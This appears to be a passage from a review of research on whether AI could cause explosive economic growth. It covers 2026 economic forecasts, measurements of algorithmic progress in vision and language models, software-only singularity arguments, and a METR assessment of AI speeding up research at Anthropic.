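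A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made the separate point that even tenfold faster growth would not establish that AI will become intelligent enough to overpower humanity.

### Economists' work in 2026

Hammond, Pethokoukis and Rinehart discuss the report directly. The economic work of 2026 concerns the same question but does not reply to the report. Forecasts still differ widely. The Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) contrasts the projection by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, of 10–20% growth a year with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.5% in total over a decade. It also summarizes a survey of 6,000 executives by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. About 70% of firms used AI, but it had had little impact on productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected it to double productivity growth over the next three.

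In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are growing explosively and that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labor. But they consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. To show how large that already is, they calculate that an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6%, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

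Moll and Imas say that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, instead of shifting to goods that still need human work or scarce materials. Someone has to buy the additional output, and companies have to invest to produce it. AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value, a danger not among the report's nine objections. Finally, automated research has to make technology improve explosively.

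The condition about buyers reflects an old worry. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay in Imas's newsletter, quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who rely on jobs for their income are also the people who buy the products. The report's model of digital workers rules out this problem by assuming that society consumes or invests everything it produces.

Not all five conditions are necessary. If the report's digital workers are cheap enough, they produce explosive growth without better technology. Having five conditions also does not by itself make explosive growth extremely unlikely. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 55% for all five to have a 5% chance of holding. If they tend to hold or fail together, each probability would have to be even lower to give the same 5%.

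Moll and Imas's forecast conflicts only partly with the report's, because they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Both forecasts would be right if growth stayed at 5% until 2041 and reached 30% in the 2050s. Moll and Imas disagree with the report about what would follow if AI became able to do most human work around 2030. The report's argument from digital workers implies explosive growth soon afterward if hardware is cheap enough, while Moll and Imas expect the economy to respond much more slowly than AI capabilities improve.

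Charles Jones has tried to measure how much bottlenecks, which he calls weak links, would reduce the gains. In an illustrative calculation described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The report's task formula gives the same result if σ is 0.2 and the displaced workers do nothing else. If those workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises 2.4-fold, or fourfold if σ is also raised to 0.5. The gain is therefore this small only if tasks are much harder to substitute than the report assumes, or if displaced workers stay idle. Even a fourfold rise would average 30% annual growth only if it happened within about five years.

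Jones and Tonetti (2026) use historical data on key sectors of the American economy to study the effects of automation. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The main benefit of automation has therefore been to move tasks from workers to machines that improve faster. A gap of three points would not produce explosive growth by itself, since automating every remaining human task would add at most about three points to growth. Explosive growth would also require building many more machines or making them improve faster.

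Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study how machines could come to improve faster. They extend semi-endogenous theory to an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips can speed up software research. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either technology leads to a further 0.5% improvement in itself and 0.6% in the other. Neither could sustain its own progress alone, but a 1% improvement in both leads to a further 1.1% in both, so progress accelerates. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

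In the paper's model, higher output also pays for more research, and growth becomes explosive if the two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, which is based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years, meaning growth in the equations becomes infinite. By comparison, the report's simpler equations imply that growth would take about 120 years to rise from 3% to 30%.

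Davidson and his co-authors find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Moll and Imas doubt that they will be. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious than Davidson and his co-authors. They conclude in the September 2025 revision of their review that automating research without also automating production might not transform the economy.

Korinek and Jones also wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) for Anthropic with other economists. It models the period from 2026 to 2030. Growth reaches 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fit the substantial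 scenario.

Even the extreme scenario's 15.4% growth is only about half the report's threshold. But one year of growth at that rate would produce most of the 19% gain that Jones's weak-link calculation attributes to replacing all cognitive labor. The scenarios include AI's effect on innovation and use their own assumptions about how production works, so the growth forecast depends heavily on these assumptions as well as on how much work AI can do.

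In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter through 2033. The peak must be at least a year old, and, as in the report, a rebound from a recession does not count. At these odds, the bet is fair if the probability of such growth is 20%. Even if Moll and Ho win in early 2034, the report's forecast could still come true, since it allows another 66 years for growth to reach 30%.

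## Erdil's work on algorithmic progress and his later views, 2022 to 2026

How soon AI could do most human work depends partly on how fast its software improves. Erdil and Besiroglu had begun to measure this rate before they wrote their review. Developers can improve an AI system by training it with more computation, more data, or better methods. Better methods let them reach the same performance with less computation, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

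### Computer vision

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and see how much computation newer methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the level of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less computation, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

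In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu objected that the measured contribution of better methods depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Better methods seem to add little if the target is easy, because early methods could have reached it with somewhat more computation, but they seem to explain everything if the target is so hard that early methods might never have reached it. In an appendix, the computation needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to reach 88% halves in less than one month.

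Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one equation to published results for more than a hundred image classifiers of different sizes and dates:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year · (year − 2012) + α_comp · log(computation)

D = β₁ + β_year · (year − 2012) + β_data · log(data)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, not the elasticity of substitution. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either computation or data limits accuracy. If two classifiers from different years used the same computation and data, the equation attributes the expected difference in their accuracy to better methods.

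The estimates of α_year and α_comp are nearly equal, at 0.159 and 0.154, so a year of new methods had about the same effect as multiplying computation by 2.8. After refitting the equation to many random resamplings of the data, Erdil and Besiroglu put the doubling time at 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. They found no clear sign that newer methods used data more efficiently.

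They also estimated how much of the total improvement came from each source. This is difficult because the sources interact, so a better method may help more when more computation is available. They averaged each source's contribution over every order in which the changes could have been made, a technique from game theory called the Shapley value. Better methods accounted for between 25% and 70% of the improvement, depending on which two classifiers they compared, and more computation accounted for roughly 30–55%. Methods mattered more in the early years and computation more in the later ones.

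### What the report uses these rates for

In the report, Erdil and Besiroglu cite both doubling times, 16 months and nine, when they argue that limits on large training runs would weaken over time. At a nine-month doubling time, the computation needed to train a given system falls about 100-fold in five years. A system that takes 10^27 operations to train, around the scale at which they think governments could enforce limits, would then take 10^25. To keep blocking it, a government would have to lower its limit 100-fold and monitor many more developers.

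The second use is in the estimate of what a digital worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu say that even a tenfold or hundredfold fall in cost from better software would strengthen their argument considerably. A tenfold gain in efficiency would bring their high estimate down to their central one. If efficiency doubled every nine months, that gain would take two and a half years.

But the published rates describe how the cost of training a system falls, while most of the cost of a digital worker comes from running it. The later work on language models shows that these two costs don't necessarily fall together.

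### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with Erdil among the co-authors. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N (the values it adjusts in training) and the amount of training text D:

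L = A/N^α + B/D^β

In this equation A, B, α and β are constants. Training takes about 6 · N · D operations. Ho and colleagues let both N and D become more effective each year. They compared about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months. Across the ten best versions, the median halving time is 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6.

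| Estimate | Task | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Cut in training computation after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images | 16 | 13-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | 9 (3.6 to 25.4) | 100-fold (5-fold to 120,000-fold) |
| Ho and colleagues | Text | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 140-fold (18-fold to 10,000-fold) |

The central estimates agree well, but a regulator would face very different problems at the two ends of these ranges. At the slow end for images, algorithmic progress would weaken a limit on training compute by only a factor of five in five years.

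Another reason not to extrapolate the trend far is that it implies better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in computation between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Some methods help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all recent language models, was worth about 7 times the computation by their estimate, but older designs can be more efficient in small models. They say their results are not compelling evidence that a very small model could match a much larger one by using every modern method. This weakens the report's case that training human-level AI would eventually become too cheap to police, because that case requires the trend to continue over many orders of magnitude.

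The results also matter for the cost of digital workers, because they suggest that the cost of running models may have fallen more slowly than the cost of training them. Running costs depend largely on the number of parameters. If a new method makes training text twice as effective, a developer can reach the same performance with half the text and half the training cost, but the model has as many parameters as before and costs as much to run. In every comparison Ho and colleagues made between an older and a newer model, better use of data contributed six to eight times as much as better use of parameters. Developers can offset part of this difference by training smaller models on more text, and the study leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

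Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in language models to more computation and the rest to better methods. Progress therefore depended heavily on spending, which grew much faster than the world economy and cannot keep doing so forever.

### Can software research sustain itself?

If AI systems take over AI research, better software could speed up the search for still better software. Suppose that the hardware is fixed and that doubling the software's efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort I then rises in step with efficiency A, and the report's equation for research becomes

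growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · A^λ = A^(λ−φ)

The outcome depends on whether r = λ/φ is above or below 1. If λ is 1 and r is 1.4, software that has become ten times as efficient improves almost twice as fast as it did at the start. With the same λ and an r of 0.7, it improves at little more than a third of its original speed, and the burst of progress fades. Researchers call the outcome when r is above 1 a software-only singularity because it needs no additional chips.

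This condition is much harder to meet than the report's condition for the whole economy, where extra output is also invested in more machines and AI workers.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil and colleagues try to measure r for software as well as for the economy. One of their cases is the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They convert its playing strength into efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling, and use a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the developers added a neural network.

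The hardest part is deciding what counts as research effort. For a chess program, it could be the work of the few people who develop it or of everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. AI research also uses large amounts of computation for experiments, and Erdil and colleagues warn that counting only researchers may miss this.

In a rough calculation for language models, r depends heavily on how research effort is measured. The paper's simplest method estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency doubled every 8.4 months. If effort is measured by computation, it doubled about every six months, so r is 6/8.4, or 0.71. Given the uncertainty in efficiency's doubling time, r could range from 0.42 to 1.33. If effort is measured by the number of researchers, and that number grew by a hypothetical 50% a year, r would be about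 2.4.

In the American figures, research effort and productivity rose together so closely that Erdil and colleagues consider 66 years of data worth about three independent observations for estimating λ and φ separately. More data of the same kind would not necessarily be enough to separate them. AI has the same problem, because computation and methods improved at the same time.

### GATE and the essays of 2025

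In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, a simulation that Erdil, Besiroglu and others built using the same elements as the report's argument. In the simulation, investment buys computing hardware, and software progress makes the hardware more effective. As the largest training runs grow, AI becomes able to do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. The tasks are complements, as in the report's model of partial automation, and expanding investment quickly is costly. With the default settings, growth rises far above historical rates before AI can do every task, and the best policy is to invest many times more in AI than companies were then spending.

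The investment result assumes that whoever decides how much to invest can foresee the payoff. Real investors can't, so the gap between the simulation and actual spending may reflect their uncertainty about AI as much as any mistake. Users of GATE also have to choose how much computation full automation would take, so its results depend on an assumption about when AI capable of full automation arrives and are not independent evidence for a date.

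That month Erdil and Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI, published the essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued that research accounts for a modest part of economic growth. They also argued that by the time an AI could do a researcher's whole job, it could also do most other jobs, so companies would already be using it widely.

The essay changes the emphasis of the 2023 report more than its theory. It seems to conflict with Epoch AI's summary of the report, which presented the feedback through research as the strongest argument for explosive growth. But in the report's equations, too, growth does not accelerate if AI takes over research while people still do everything else. The essay does reject a popular account in which AI transforms research first and the rest of the economy later.

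At the time, Erdil thought such AI was a long way off. In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil expected AI to take 30 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about whether acting independently over long periods is much harder for AI than the specialized skills it already had. Erdil argued for the longer timeline in an April 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, and also doubted there that software research could take off without much more hardware.

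In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, Erdil and Besiroglu said AI with general human abilities was about three decades away. They had just left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. None of this contradicts the report, which is about what would happen by 2100 and gives no date for the AI's arrival.

### The debate of November 2026

By November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. If full automation means the same thing as the AI discussed in 2025, his estimate had moved about 15 years earlier in a year and a half.

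Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Patel summarizes Erdil's view as about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the conversation, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10–20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Both consider this difference fairly small and think either probability is high enough to require serious planning.

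Erdil accepts that better AI helps researchers. But he doubts that, with hardware and real-world data fixed, the resulting feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude, until something like ten years of progress took six months. Kokotajlo expects fully automated research to remove today's limits quickly, including AI's need for large amounts of data to learn.

Three weeks earlier, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had published the most direct evidence so far on whether such a loop has started. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on its models, computation and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards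 Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. If so, the pace without that help would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI made research about 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

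The estimate also cannot be converted into a new doubling time for algorithmic progress. The older studies measured how much computation it took to reach a fixed level of performance on one kind of task. METR measured how fast whole models improve, which also reflects larger training runs and the improvements that the study of language models left out.

Erdil can reply that a doubled pace is far from an intelligence explosion, since ten years of progress in six months would be 20 times the old pace. Anthropic also kept adding hardware, so its record cannot show what would happen if hardware stayed fixed. If r for software is below 1, AI could still speed up research for as long as companies keep buying chips, but the effect would fade when they stopped.

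Cotra (2026) draws the opposite lesson in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

The research equation gives this side some support. Suppose that research effort normally grows fourfold a year, as computation did, that λ is 1, and that AI doubles the effort once. The pace of progress doubles immediately, but new ideas then get harder to find more quickly, and a year later the pace is only about 14% above its old level, whatever the value of r. To keep the pace doubled, effort would have to grow 16-fold a year. So if Anthropic's pace did stay doubled for a year, a single boost from AI is not enough to explain it, and AI's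 contribution must have kept growing. METR's finding that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 fits this account.

Even a compounding acceleration might not spread to all work. Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks where developers can easily check whether a model has succeeded, but Erdil's forecast for 2040 covers every kind of work. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
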